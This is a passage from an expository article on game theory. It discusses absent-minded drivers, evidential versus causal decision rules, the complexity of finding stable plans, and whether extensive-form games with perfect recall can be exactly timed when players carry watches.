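| Evidential, halfer | 5/2, 2: Left | 3/2, 2: Right |
| Evidential, thirder | 5/3, 8/3: Right | 1, 8/3: Right |
| Causal, halfer | 5/2, 1: Left | 3/2, 1: Left |

A thirder accounts for the second waking after tails by giving tails more probability, and an evidential decision theorist does so by counting the payoff from both wakings. Someone who does both counts the second waking twice and chooses Right even when Left is better, while someone who does neither ignores it and makes the opposite mistake. For the driver, evidential decision theory with thirding gives Milano and Perea's 0.53, and causal decision theory with Z-consistent beliefs gives the 0.74 above.

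An evidential halfer at an intersection gives each plan the value it had in the bar, so he keeps to 2/3, as Schwarz's halfer did. On the road with three exits, he accepts only one of the three plans, always exiting, while a causal thirder accepts all three.

Evidential decision theory therefore does some of the selecting that Aumann and colleagues leave to the planning stage, but it can't do all of it when there is more than one information set. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* illustrates this with a game in which the player may choose L, C or R at one information set, possibly twice, and X or Y at another. He gets 5 for the sequence L, R, X and 1 for R, Y. Every other sequence gives him 0.

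- Planning C and X is worth 0. It passes the causal test, because no single change of action brings a payoff. It fails the evidential test, because tossing a coin between L and R at the first set would raise the payoff to 5/4.
- Planning R and Y is worth 1. It passes both tests, because the player would have to change his behaviour at both sets to do better.
- Tossing a coin between L and R and then playing X is worth 5/4, and no plan is worth more.

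Every optimal plan passes the evidential test, and every plan that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one. A one-player game always has an optimal plan, so it has at least one plan that passes both tests. Without absentmindedness, the same plans pass both tests.

### How hard it is to find a stable plan

The step in the proof that connected a player's gain at an information set to the slope of his payoff in the bar also works in reverse. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that the plans that pass the causal test are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the payoff function, where no small permitted change improves the payoff to a first approximation. These include every local maximum and some points that are not local maxima, such as 7/30 on the road with three exits.

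A computer can therefore look for a stable plan by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. But the paper shows that finding a stable plan to high precision is at least as hard as every problem in the class CLS (continuous local search). CLS contains the problems that are in both PPAD, which captures the difficulty of finding many kinds of Nash equilibrium, and PLS, which captures the difficulty of local search among discrete options. This hardness result holds even without absentmindedness, and also for absent-minded players with a single information set and no chance moves.

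Finding a stable plan is still probably easier than finding the best one. The problem of finding a stable plan is in CLS when it is easy to put a lower limit on how often the player visits any information set he reaches at all, as in the driver's problem and variants of Sleeping Beauty. A problem in CLS can't be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers believe is false. But this helps little if the player wants a *good* stable plan, because deciding whether some stable plan reaches a given payoff is also NP-hard, under both the causal and the evidential test.

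*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) proves that one version of regret matching converges to plans that pass the causal test. The strategies that Tewolde and colleagues computed for their 61 problems approximate such plans, so their algorithms quickly found stable strategies, but not necessarily those with the best payoff.

The causal test has another advantage in games with several players. When players forget, these games can lack a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. *Imperfect-Recall Games* extends the causal test to these games, and an equilibrium under the extended test always exists.

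### Drivers in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (2002), in *Absent-Minded Drivers in the Lab*, tested Gilboa's model by having two people play a single driver, one at each intersection. They compared pairs who stayed together over repeated trips with participants who changed partners. With repetition, people learned to coordinate on the equilibrium in which one exits and the other continues. A single absent-minded driver could not do this, which supports the complaint that Gilboa's game is a different problem.

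The other approach is to make one person lose track of which intersection they are at. Deck and Sarangi (2009) gave participants five seconds per map and a second task to distract them, and showed each map twice. Participants exited more often than the best plan prescribes. But when Deck and Sarangi asked for plans in advance, participants had to name a single action for both intersections, so they could not plan to randomise separately at each.

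Levati and colleagues removed this difference by having the computer draw afresh from imaginary urns at each intersection in both stages. They tested 144 students in Jena, 36 in each of four versions. In two versions, a participant's first encounter with a map counted for the first intersection and the later encounter for the second. In the other two, the computer assigned the encounters to the intersections at random, so even a participant with perfect memory could not know which intersection he was deciding for.

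Participants decided at both encounters, though the second decision had no effect if they had exited at the first. This design does not change the theoretical dispute. With payoffs of 0, 4 and 1, someone who planned to continue with probability 2/3 and thinks that a new urn will govern both intersections should still switch to 1/3, while someone who treats the other urn as fixed should still be indifferent between exiting and continuing.

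Participants understood the task well enough for their plans to follow the theory. Across the ten maps that should produce the conflict, the average plan correlated at 0.91 with the best plan. At the action stage, the probability they gave to continuing averaged 69% of the planned probability when the encounters came in order, and 85% when the computer assigned them at random. The drop was statistically significant in 37 of the 40 comparisons, one for each map in each version.

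Memory explains little of this. When the encounters came in order, participants put about two or three more "continue" balls per hundred in the urn at the first intersection than at the second, after controlling for progress through the session. Levati and colleagues also asked half the participants to bet on which intersection they were at. These participants chose the safest bet 85% of the time when memory could have helped them and 81% when it could not.

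But the participants may have revised their plans for a different reason than the one Piccione and Rubinstein gave. Even when the computer assigned the encounters at random, participants exited more often if they had guessed that they were at the second intersection, although the guess was no more accurate than a coin toss. On one map, the best plan was to exit immediately, but some participants put "continue" balls in the urn. That would have been right only if they had known they were at the second intersection, where continuing paid 30 and exiting paid 10. Levati and colleagues suggest that people who have lost track of where they are still act partly as if they knew. If so, the participants may have changed their plans without considering whether the new urn would apply to one intersection or both.

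## Games with perfect recall that agents with a clock cannot play

Perfect recall rules out the absent-minded driver, but not every game that people would be unable to play. Jakobsen and colleagues give an example with one coin toss and two guesses, in which nobody has to forget anything.

### A coin and two guesses

An organiser tosses a coin without showing the result to the two players. The organiser then asks each player in turn to guess whether they are going first or second, starting with player 1 on heads and player 2 on tails. Neither player hears the other's guess. A right guess pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0.

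The tree has eight endings, one for each combination of the coin and the two guesses. Player 1 has a single information set with three nodes. At one node the coin has landed heads and nobody has guessed yet. At the other two it has landed tails, and player 2 has already guessed "first" or "second". Player 2's information set is the same, with the players swapped and heads and tails swapped.

The game has perfect recall because each player moves exactly once on every path. Player 1's experience is therefore the same one-item list at all three of his nodes.

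If he guesses "first" with probability *g*, he is right with probability

½ × *g* + ½ × (1 − *g*) = ½.

So he expects ½ whatever he does, and so does player 2.

Now suppose the organiser tosses the coin at noon, asks one player at one o'clock and the other at two. If the players have watches and know this timetable, they guess "first" at one o'clock and "second" at two, and both win every time. The timetable has split each player's information set in two, so they are now playing a different game, worth twice as much to them.

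Asking for one move per hour would be fine in many other games. Jakobsen and colleagues mention Texas Hold'em poker, where every action is public. The players already know how many moves have been made, so they learn nothing more from a clock.

### Two variants

In a variant we can call the heads-only game, player 1 guesses first if the coin lands heads and does not guess if it lands tails. Player 2 guesses either way and must not be able to tell whether player 1 has already guessed. The organiser can ensure this by reserving one o'clock for player 1, leaving it unused on tails, and always asking player 2 at two. Always asking the first question at one o'clock would again reveal too much, because player 2's turn would come at one on tails and at two on heads.

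If player 1 hears nothing at one o'clock, he can work out that the coin landed tails. This does no harm because he has no moves left in which to use the information.

Another possible workaround for the original game is to ask both players at once as soon as the coin has landed, on the grounds that neither guess affects the other and so their order doesn't matter. Jakobsen and colleagues block this with a variant called the knockout game, in which the second player is asked only if the first player guessed right. If the first guess is wrong, the game ends and both players get nothing. The organiser therefore has to hear the first answer before knowing whether to ask for the second.

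The knockout rule slightly changes the players' incentives. Guessing "first" still gives a player ½ on average. Guessing "second" wins only if the other player went first and guessed "first", which happens at most half the time, so "first" is never the worse choice. If both players always guess "first", each wins exactly when they go first. With watches and a question every hour, they can both win every time, as before.

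The organiser could still ask both players at once and discard the second player's answer if the first player is wrong. Like handing a referee complete strategies in advance, this doesn't count as playing the tree, because it collects a guess from a player who never moves on that path.

### Why no timetable works

A fixed timing assigns each node of the tree a non-negative time, at least one unit later than the time of the node just before it. The timing is exact if all nodes in the same information set have the same time. The times don't have to be whole numbers, but rounding them all down gives whole numbers that still meet both conditions.

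With perfect recall, an exact fixed timing also prevents a player from using the times of his earlier moves to tell which node he is at. He passes through the same earlier information sets on the way to every node in his current one, so he made those moves at the same times whichever node he has reached.

The heads-only game has an exact fixed timing, with the coin at time 0, player 1 at time 1 and player 2 at time 2. The original game has none. To see this, suppose it had one, and let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the times at which the organiser always asks player 1 and player 2. On heads, player 2 moves after player 1, so

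*t*₂ ≥ *t*₁ + 1.

On tails, player 1 moves after player 2, so

*t*₁ ≥ *t*₂ + 1.

Together these give *t*₁ ≥ *t*₁ + 2, which is impossible. The same proof works for the knockout game, since either player can still come before the other.

The organiser can hide the order from one of the players, but not from both. Suppose player 1 always gets his question at two o'clock, while player 2 gets hers at three on heads and at one on tails. Player 1 learns nothing from his watch and wins half the time, while player 2 wins every time. Swapping their schedules would hide the order from player 2 instead.

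The organiser could instead draw the timetable at random, so that a player who gets a question at two o'clock might be going first or second. For a random timing to be exact, the times a player has seen must have the same probability distribution at every node of an information set. In the original game, player 1's question must therefore come at the same average time, *m*₁, on heads as on tails, and player 2's must likewise come at the same average time, *m*₂. On heads, every possible timetable puts player 2's question at least one unit after player 1's, so *m*₂ ≥ *m*₁ + 1. On tails, *m*₁ ≥ *m*₂ + 1, which gives the same contradiction as before.

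This argument works for any game. If a game has an exact random timing, giving each node its average time produces an exact fixed timing. (If very long delays make an average infinite, medians work instead.) So a game with no exact fixed timing is not exactly timeable. Random delays can make the players' extra information in such a game as small as the organiser likes, but they can't remove it.

### Merging the information sets

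The contradiction is easy to spot with one coin and two players. For larger trees, Jakobsen and colleagues prove that three conditions are equivalent:

1. The game has an exact fixed timing.
2. It is possible to draw the tree so that every node is lower than the node before it, and two nodes are at the same height if and only if they belong to the same information set.
3. If we merge each information set into a single point and keep the arrows of the tree, the graph has no directed cycle. That is, no route along the arrows leads back to where it started.

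We can turn a timing into a drawing by rounding the times to whole numbers and placing each node at a depth equal to its rounded time. Two different information sets may have the same time, so we shift each set by its own small fraction of a unit to separate them. Every arrow then points down. The arrows still point down after we merge the nodes of an information set, because those nodes are all at the same height, so no route can return to its start.

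If a graph has no cycles, we can turn it back into a timing by numbering its points so that every arrow runs from a smaller number to a larger one, and using the numbers as times. To find such a numbering, we pick a point with no incoming arrows, give it the next number, delete it along with its arrows, and repeat. A finite graph without cycles always has such a point, because if every point had an incoming arrow, we could follow arrows backwards until we reached some point twice, and the graph would have a cycle.

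For the original game, the merged graph has three points: the coin, player 1's information set and player 2's. We can leave out the endings because they can't be part of a cycle. Arrows go from the coin to both players. Heads adds an arrow from player 1 to player 2, and tails adds one from player 2 to player 1. These two arrows form a cycle, so the game is not exactly timeable.

In the heads-only game, player 2 never moves before player 1, so there is no arrow from her to him and no cycle. Numbering the points in the order coin, player 1, player 2 gives the timetable we already had. The knockout game keeps all four arrows, so it has a cycle and no timetable.

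Some of the earlier games are just as quick to check.

| Game | Perfect recall? | Cycle after merging | Exactly timeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game with folding and raising | Yes | None | Yes |
| Coin and two guesses | Yes | Player 1 to player 2 and back | No |
| Example 3, with the forgotten first choice | No | None | Yes |
| Absent-minded driver | No | Intersection to itself | No |

The driver's two intersections merge into one point, and the road between them becomes an arrow from that point to itself. The nodes that the player confuses in Example 3 are equally deep, so a clock doesn't help him tell them apart. Neither perfect recall nor exact timeability implies the other.

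Luckraz and Pansera (2022), in *A Note on the Concept of Time in Extensive Games*, also separate the two properties. They call a game time structured if one can number its information sets so that the numbers increase along every path. They credit Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges with an earlier example, from 2008, of a two-player game with perfect recall but no time structure.

In that game each player has three information sets, and four of the six form a cycle: player 2's second set comes before player 1's second, which comes before player 2's third, which comes before player 1's third, which comes before player 2's second. Comparing the sets in pairs doesn't reveal the cycle, because no two of them ever occur in both orders. If we remove the link from player 1's third set to player 2's second, as Luckraz and Pansera do, we can put all six sets in order.

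A computer can run the test in time proportional to the size of the tree. Every node except the root contributes one arrow, from the information set of the node before it to its own. A tree with *n* nodes therefore has at most *n* − 1 arrows after merging. Repeatedly deleting points with no incoming arrows handles each arrow at most once. If points remain but none can be deleted, there is a cycle.

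In the 2016 conference version of their work, Jakobsen and colleagues say they hope to persuade readers that timeability should be a standard assumption, like perfect recall. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) repeats their definition and discusses untimeable games alongside games with imperfect recall, as two unrealistic kinds of game that the extensive form allows.

Some authors use the word "timeable" more strictly. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* calls a game timeable only if all nodes in an information set are the same number of moves from the root. The heads-only game fails this condition, since player 2 is one move from the root on tails and two on heads. We can fix this by inserting an idle chance move, with only one outcome, on the tails branch, which makes player 2's nodes equally deep. The same fix works for any exactly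 timeable game if we take its times to be whole numbers and fill every empty time slot with an idle move.

### Why it takes two players

The theorem implies that this obstruction never arises in a game with only one player (not counting chance) if that player has perfect recall. Every such game is exactly timeable.

Each point in the merged graph has a count, the number of moves the player has made before reaching it. All nodes in an information set have the same count, because perfect recall means the player's experience is the same at each of them. A chance node is a single node of the tree, so it also has only one count. Following an arrow out of one of the player's information sets raises the count by one, and following an arrow out of a chance node leaves it unchanged.

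Suppose there were a cycle. Going round it once would have to bring the count back to where it started, so the cycle couldn't include any of the player's information sets and would consist of chance nodes alone. But merging doesn't affect chance nodes, so the original tree would already contain the cycle, which is impossible because a tree has no cycles.

The organiser of such a game can ask the player for one move each day at noon and fit any chance moves in between. The player can then learn from the calendar only how many moves he has made, which he already remembers.

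With two players there are two separate counts, and perfect recall doesn't ensure that they are consistent with each other. In *Recall in extensive form games*, Ritzberger treats an ordering of information sets as part of perfect recall, but each player in the coin game has only one set to order. The conflict appears only when we try to put both players' sets on one timeline.

If one person played both parts, she would already have answered player 2's question when she reached player 1's after tails, but not after heads. Both cases are in the same information set, so she would have to forget having answered. The tree would then have imperfect recall, although not absentmindedness. With two people, nobody has to forget anything, because each only has to be unaware of whether the other has already answered. In either version, a player with a watch could tell the two cases apart.

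### What the proof assumes

The length of the unit required between moves has no effect on whether an exact timing exists. If player 2 moves even slightly later than player 1 on heads, and slightly earlier on tails, we need *t*₁ < *t*₂ and *t*₂ < *t*₁, which is a contradiction. But if successive moves could be simultaneous, the organiser could assign time 0 to every node of every tree, and every game would have an exact timing. The knockout game also needs a gap for a practical reason, since the organiser can't ask the second player before the first has answered, and answering takes time.

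Luckraz (2026), in *Time Structure in Infinite Extensive Games*, relaxes this requirement while extending the theory to infinite games. If two information sets occur in both orders, Luckraz puts them in one group and lets them share a time. Times have to increase only from one group to another. The coin game then has a time structure in this weak sense, with both players asked at the same time. The knockout game has one too, although the organiser can't ask its players at the same time without leaving the tree. Luckraz also ignores arrows from an information set to itself, so even the absent-minded driver's game has a weak time structure. The cycle of four information sets in von Stengel and Forges's game still rules one out. These times may be useful for ordering information sets, but they don't give an organiser a timetable for asking one question after another.

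The proof also assumes that the players know the protocol, so the organiser might try to keep the timetable secret.

If the players agree on which timetables are possible and how likely each one is, a secret timetable is just a random one to them, so the argument about averages applies and at least one of them will learn something from the time. Lying doesn't work reliably either. Suppose the organiser tells player 1 that his question always comes at two o'clock, and player 2 that hers always comes at three. The organiser can keep both promises on heads, but on tails player 2 has to go first, so the organiser must break one of the promises and somebody will notice.

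A watch is also more useful to a player who knows when the game began. In Battigalli and Generoso's format, the first message of the game goes to every player, even those who won't move for some time. They do this so that everyone knows the game has started, but anyone who gets the message can also start a stopwatch.

Finally, the proof compares player 1's time with player 2's, so both players need to work out the time on a common scale. One watch could show London time and the other Tokyo time, or one could run twice as fast as the other, as long as the players know how to convert their readings. A player can't do this if the organiser can secretly speed up or slow down their watch, or if they have no clock.

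Jakobsen and colleagues write at one point that games without such an ordering "cannot model any real world strategic situation", but their proof supports this only for situations in which the agents have a reliable sense of time.

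## Conditions on the order of information sets

The idea that information sets should come in a definite order predates the argument about clocks. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's staged games, a player always knows how many moves came before their own. Kuhn dropped this restriction in 1953. In his trees, an information set may contain points at different depths, so a player may have to move without knowing whether the game is at its second move or its third.

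*Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* recounts that von Neumann and Morgenstern distinguished two ways for one move to come before another. It can happen earlier, or the person making the later move can know its result. Knowing the result implies that the move happened earlier, but a move can happen earlier without the later player knowing anything about it. Order in time is also transitive, while knowledge need not be. For example, Bob may see Ann's move, and Chloe may see Bob's without seeing Ann's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern based the tree on who knows what and treated time as irrelevant.

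### Counting the moves

In a von Neumann game, all points in an information set have the same number of points before them. This is the stricter sense of "timeable", which *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) also uses.

Every von Neumann game is exactly timeable, because we can set the time of each point to the number of points before it. Each point then comes one unit after the previous one, and all points in an information set have the same time.

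The converse fails, as the heads-only game shows. Battigalli and Generoso discuss a better-known case, Selten's horse. Ann moves first. If she goes down, Chloe moves next, and if she goes across, Bob does. Bob can go down, which gives Chloe the move, or across, which ends the game. Chloe doesn't know whether Ann or Bob went down, so one of her two decision points comes after one move and the other after two. An organiser can still hide which point she is at by asking Ann at one o'clock, Bob at two and Chloe at three.

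The organiser also has to be careful about what Chloe hears while she waits. If she gets the message "Ann moved" only when Ann goes across, she will have to forget it by her own turn. Battigalli and Generoso solve this by adding an idle move after Ann goes down, so that Chloe can get the same message either way. The extra move turns the horse into a von Neumann game.

### What players know while others move

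A standard game tree specifies what a player knows only when it is her turn. Suppose we want to specify what she knows at every other point too, so that she always remembers what she knew earlier. The economist Giacomo Bonanno proved that we can do this if and only if the game is a von Neumann game and the players remember, at each of their moves, what they knew at their earlier moves.

Suppose Chloe can't tell point *x* from point *y*, and *x* has five points before it. At *x* she remembers what she knew at the last of the five. Since *y* looks the same to her, the path to *y* must also contain a point that she couldn't tell from that one. The path to *that* point must contain one that she couldn't tell from the fourth, and so on back to the first. So *y* has at least five points before it. The same argument with *x* and *y* swapped shows that both have the same number of points before them.

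Conversely, suppose the players in a von Neumann game remember at their own moves. While a player waits, we tell her only how many moves have taken place and what she learned at her own turns. Any two paths to the same information set take her through the same earlier information sets at the same move counts. The paths therefore look alike to her at every step, so she never has to forget anything.

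Perfect recall requires much less than this. It depends only on the lists of a player's own information sets and actions, so she may notice and forget anything in between. In the coin-and-guess game, a player who noticed every move as it happened would know when her turn came whether the other player had already guessed. In the tree, she does not know this. Perfect recall allows her either to have noticed nothing or to have noticed and forgotten.

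Battigalli and Generoso give an example in which only the forgetting is strange. Chloe picks Ann or Bob, and the person she picks goes left or right. Dave then moves, knowing which way that person went but not who it was. Dave moves only once, so he has perfect recall. But if he watches Chloe choose, he must forget her choice before his own turn, and nothing in the standard tree rules this out. Since this is a von Neumann game, the lapse can be avoided by hiding Chloe's choice from him from the start.

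Battigalli and Generoso's proposal to describe messages and memory separately makes it easier to say what has gone wrong in such cases. An online chess platform shows players a log of the whole game, while blind chess players hear only the latest move and have to remember the rest. The same information sets can describe both, but in blind chess they depend on the players' memories. Battigalli and Generoso prove that players with perfect memory have perfect recall whatever messages they get, and that every tree with perfect recall can arise from players with perfect memory. Trees with imperfect recall, including the driver's, arise when the players' memories are imperfect.

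A watch doesn't fit neatly into either half of this description. In the coin-and-guess game, each player could get one message when the game starts and another when it is their turn, and remember both perfectly. Neither message reveals the order, but the players can work it out from the time between the two messages. To include the watch in the rules, we would have to send every player a message at every tick. Battigalli and Generoso's simpler class of games, which they call multistage, works in much the same way. Every player gets a message after every stage and always knows which stage the game has reached.

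### Order within one player's memory

Perfect recall requires some ordering, but only of each player's own information sets. In *Perfect Recall*, Ritzberger (1997) splits the condition into this ordering, a memory requirement, and the player's inability to deduce anything extra from her own past choices. He concludes that perfect recall doesn't necessarily follow from rationality, because rationality doesn't imply the ordering, though one can argue that the rest follows once the ordering is in place. He later took a stronger position with Alós-Ferrer, that perfect recall is mandatory for games between rational players.

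In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 6, a single player's information sets have no order. We can picture them as a red door and a blue door, and the player can stop or continue at each. If chance picks R, he comes to the red door first and then, if he continues, the blue one. If chance picks L, the order is reversed. He sees the colour of the door in front of him but doesn't know what chance picked or whether he has already been through the other door.

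Suppose he gets 3 for stopping at the first door he comes to, 0 for stopping at the second, and 2 for going through both. (These invented payoffs reproduce Piccione and Rubinstein's result.) His best plan is to stop at whichever door he reaches first, which guarantees him 3. Suppose instead that he plans to go through both. At the red door, he thinks it equally likely that this is his first door or his second, so stopping is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 he gets by continuing. Going through the red door and stopping at the blue one, if it is still to come, is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. The same calculation applies at the blue door. So he has no reason at either door to change his plan, even though the best plan is worth 3 and his is worth 2.

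Piccione and Rubinstein use Example 6 to show that a time-consistent plan can be suboptimal even without absentmindedness. They also prove that every time-consistent plan is optimal in a game without absentmindedness if, whenever a chance move separates two histories that end in the same information set, both histories have taken the player through the same information sets. Example 6 fails this condition because the player may reach the red door directly or by way of the blue one.

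### Believing one thing and planning for another

A missing order also causes problems for sequential equilibrium in games with several players. Sequential equilibrium, a widely used refinement of Nash equilibrium due to David Kreps and Robert Wilson, gives each player a strategy and a belief at every information set, including those that nobody expects to reach. The strategy must be a best response given the belief. To find beliefs at those unexpected sets, one supposes that everybody makes mistakes with small probabilities, applies Bayes' rule, and lets the probabilities shrink to zero.

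Jakobsen and colleagues mention an example by Kreps and Garey Ramey whose only sequential equilibrium requires a player to respond to strategies that don't fit her beliefs. Jörgen Weibull observed in lecture notes that such examples work only because their information sets have no order. He argued that sequential equilibrium belongs to games with chronologically ordered information sets. His definition of a chronological order amounts to an exact fixed timing.

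A simpler game than Kreps and Ramey's illustrates the problem. A gatekeeper can end the game, ask player 1 to move, or ask player 2 to move. Whoever is asked first can stop the game or pass it to the other player, who can also stop or pass. Neither player can tell whether they are first or second. Everyone expects the gatekeeper to end the game, and expects player 2 to stop if she gets a turn.

Now player 1 unexpectedly gets a turn. The gatekeeper may have asked him first by mistake, which happens one time in a million. Or the gatekeeper may have asked player 2 first and she then passed by mistake, each of which happens one time in a thousand. These two explanations are equally likely, and they stay equally likely if we shrink all the probabilities in the right proportions. So he can reasonably believe there is an even chance that player 2 has just passed. But a sequential equilibrium has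 him assume that she will certainly stop if he is first and passes, so he holds incompatible views about the same decision by the same person.

In a game with a chronological order, he couldn't be in this position. Player 2's information set would always come before his or always after it, so he would need a view about what she had done or what she would do, but never both. This is a good reason to restrict sequential equilibrium as Weibull suggests, though the restriction doesn't make every belief easy to explain. Suppose that in an exactly timeable game, players 1 and 2 each stop or pass without seeing the other's choice, and player 3 gets a turn unless both stop. If everybody expected both to stop, and their mistakes are equally rare, player 3 will be certain that exactly one of them passed and think it equally likely to be either. No single pair of strategies produces that belief, because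 if each sometimes passes independently, sometimes both do.

### Players who don't know their place in the queue

Weibull recommended a domain for one solution concept. Jakobsen and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that games without a chronological order can't model any real situation. Economists have published models that this claim would rule out.

Nishihara (1997), in *A resolution of N-person prisoners' dilemma*, uses one to explain cooperation. In a prisoners' dilemma, each person does better by defecting whatever the others do, but they all do badly if everyone defects. In Nishihara's game, the players move in a random order and learn something about what the others have done. A later article in Japanese, *非協力探知型情報構造によるN人囚人のジレンマの解消* (2008), explains that players can observe each other's defections and that anyone who moves after a defection also defects. If the payoffs meet a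 certain condition, there is a Nash equilibrium in which everybody cooperates.

For example, suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player who has seen no defection is equally likely to be first or to be second after a cooperator. If he cooperates, he gets 3 in either case. If he defects, he gets 4 if he is second but 1 if he is first, because the other player will see it and defect too. Defecting therefore averages 2.5, so he cooperates.

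Each player moves once, so the game has perfect recall. But either player's "no defection so far" information set can come before the other's, which gives the same cycle as in the coin-and-guess game, and no exact timing exists. Watches raised the players' payoffs in that game, but they lower them here. If the players have watches and know that the questions come at one o'clock and two, the player asked at two will defect and hope for 4. The player asked at one will foresee this and defect as well, so they get 1 each instead of 3.

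If there is a last possible hour, an organiser cannot save cooperation by drawing the hours at random. A player asked at that hour must be second, so he defects. A player asked an hour earlier who has seen no defection also does better by defecting. He gets 1 instead of 0 if he is first, because the other player will defect whatever he does, and 4 instead of 3 if he is second. The same argument then rules out cooperation at each earlier hour, however well the random draw hides the order at a typical hour.

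Cooperation can survive without a deadline. Suppose the organiser rolls a die every hour and the game starts on the first six. The organiser asks one player at that hour and the other an hour later. A player who is asked after the first hour and has seen no defection can work out from his watch that he is first with probability 5/11 and second with probability 6/11. Defecting is therefore worth 5/11 × 1 + 6/11 × 4, or about 2.64, which is still less than 3. A player asked at the first hour knows that he is first, and he cooperates because the other player will then cooperate too. Players do learn something about the order from their watches, as the theorem requires, but never enough to change what they do.

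So the tree may still model something real, even though Jakobsen and colleagues are right that nobody can enforce it exactly on players with watches. People could behave as Nishihara's model predicts, provided they can't foresee a last moment and the time reveals little about their place in the order. In *The Expected Number of Cooperators in the N‐Person Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Nishihara (2008) also finds that, for a range of cases of the random-order dilemma, the expected number of cooperators is highest when cooperation is imperfect.

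Andrea Gallice and Ignacio Monzón published a related model in 2019, in which people decide one after another whether to contribute to a public good. They see what some of their predecessors did but don't know their own position, and everybody may contribute in equilibrium because each hopes to influence those who come later. A donor to a long-running appeal might well be in this position. If gifts arrive irregularly and the appeal has no closing date, knowing the time won't help him much in estimating how many people are still to come.

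### A model with the clock built in

Some computer scientists have accepted Jakobsen and colleagues' claim in full. In *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) call a game "well-behaved" if it is timeable and has perfect recall. They write that any game played against people in the real world must meet both conditions.

Kovařík and colleagues object to game trees mainly for the reason behind Bonanno's theorem, that a tree doesn't record what players know when it isn't their turn. Programs that play poker break the game into smaller parts, which requires knowing which information is public. The tree alone doesn't determine this. Kovařík and colleagues report that the best existing method for recovering it finds only five public states along a simple path of limit Texas Hold'em, where one would expect twelve.

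They propose starting instead from a factored-observation stochastic game. At each step, the active players act, the state of the world changes, and every player gets an observation with a public part and a private part. Even a player who does nothing notices that a step has passed, so every player can always count the steps.

If we write such a game as a tree and delete what the waiting players know, we get a von Neumann game with perfect recall. Kovařík and colleagues prove that every von Neumann game with perfect recall can arise in this way. They extend this result to the other exactly timeable games by adding idle moves, which at most squares the size of the tree, up to a constant factor.

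This doesn't provide new evidence that real games must be timeable, because the model gives every player a step counter from the start. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that they could represent untimeable games by letting players miss some steps, but doubt that this would be desirable. They rely on Jakobsen and colleagues for the view that untimeable games are of no practical interest.

Kovařík and colleagues add a distinction that matters for games of unlimited length. Suppose I may keep eating cookies for as long as I keep rolling sixes, and my opponent, who moves after me, isn't supposed to know how many I ate. No fixed time is late enough for my opponent's move, because my run of sixes can be arbitrarily long. This game is untimeable only because successive moves have to be at least one unit of time apart. If I could eat each cookie in half the time of the one before, I would always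 finish within a fixed period. Kovařík and colleagues consider such games fairly benign. They call games "truly obscure" if they have a cycle, because these remain untimeable however long or short the gaps between moves are. Nishihara's dilemma has such a cycle, but its situation, in which people don't know how many others have already decided, isn't very obscure.

### Perfect recall against exact timeability

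Since perfect recall and exact timeability are independent, there are four kinds of game.

| | Exactly timeable | Not exactly timeable |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall | Poker | Coin and two guesses; Nishihara's dilemma |
| Imperfect recall | Example 2 | Absent-minded driver; Example 6 |

A watch would not help the player in Example 2, but it would help the driver, whose information set contains both a point and its successor.

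Example 6 belongs in the same category as the absent-minded driver game, even though no path goes through either of its doors twice. The red door can come before or after the blue one, so merging the game's information sets gives the same cycle as in the coin-and-guess game. But here one person makes both moves, so he has to forget the first door by the time he reaches the second.

A different notation for game trees can represent these two games but not the driver's. In *Specifying Nodes as Sets of Actions*, Streufert (2012) identifies each point of a tree by the set of actions that lead to it, ignoring their order, and finds that this excludes only games with absent-minded players. In Example 6, "chance picked R, continued at red" is enough to identify a point, and sets of actions also identify the points in the coin-and-guess game. But the driver reaches the second intersection by continuing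 once and the motel by continuing twice, and a set can't contain the same action twice. Without the order of his actions, or at least a count of them, the second intersection and the motel would be the same point.

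## Hiding the order of play with random delays

The organiser of the coin-and-guess game cannot keep both players from learning something from their watches, but random delays can make what they learn very small. Jakobsen and colleagues show that this works for every game with perfect recall. A few days of hourly slots are enough for the coin game, but some larger games would need far longer than the universe has existed.

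### A random start

Suppose the organiser draws a whole number *i* from 1 to *N* − 1, with every number equally likely, and asks one player at time *i* and the other at time *i* + 1. With *N* = 101, the first question comes at some time from 1 to 100 and the second at some time from 2 to 101. A player asked at time 1 knows he is first, and a player asked at time 101 knows he is second. At any time in between, a player is equally likely to be first or second, just as he was without a watch. So neither player learns anything unless the organiser draws 1 or 100, and the watches are useless with probability (*N* − 3)/(*N* − 1) = 0.98.

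Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For two random quantities *X* and *Y* it is

δ(*X*, *Y*) = Σ max(Pr(*X* = *x*) − Pr(*Y* = *x*), 0),

where the sum runs over all possible values *x*. We add up how much likelier each value is under *X* than under *Y*, and ignore the values that are less likely. The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no value in common. In the coin game, time 1 is the only time that is likelier for the first question than for the second. It has probability 1/100 for the first and 0 for the second, so the distance is 1/(*N* − 1) = 0.01.

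*A numbers-on-foreheads game* (Jakobsen, 2015) shows that this distance is also the value of a bet. A fair coin picks one of the two distributions, and a gambler sees a value drawn from it. He wins a dollar if he names the right distribution and loses a dollar otherwise. If he bets as well as possible, he expects to win δ dollars, so he is right with probability (1 + δ)/2. A player with a watch is in the same position, so when the start is random, the watch raises his chance of winning only from 0.5 to 0.505.

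An ε-timing is a random timing in which, for any two points in the same information set, the distributions of the times the player has seen differ by at most ε. These times include those of the player's own earlier moves. The random start is a 0.01-timing of the coin game.

No other timetable of the same length does better. The conflict that ruled out an exact timing also means that at least one player's average time differs by at least one unit between heads and tails. If all the times lie in a range of length *T*, the total variation distance between that player's time distributions under heads and tails must then be at least 1/*T*. Here *T* is 100, and the random start achieves exactly 1/100. Halving the leak would therefore require a timetable twice as long.

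### What a clock can be worth

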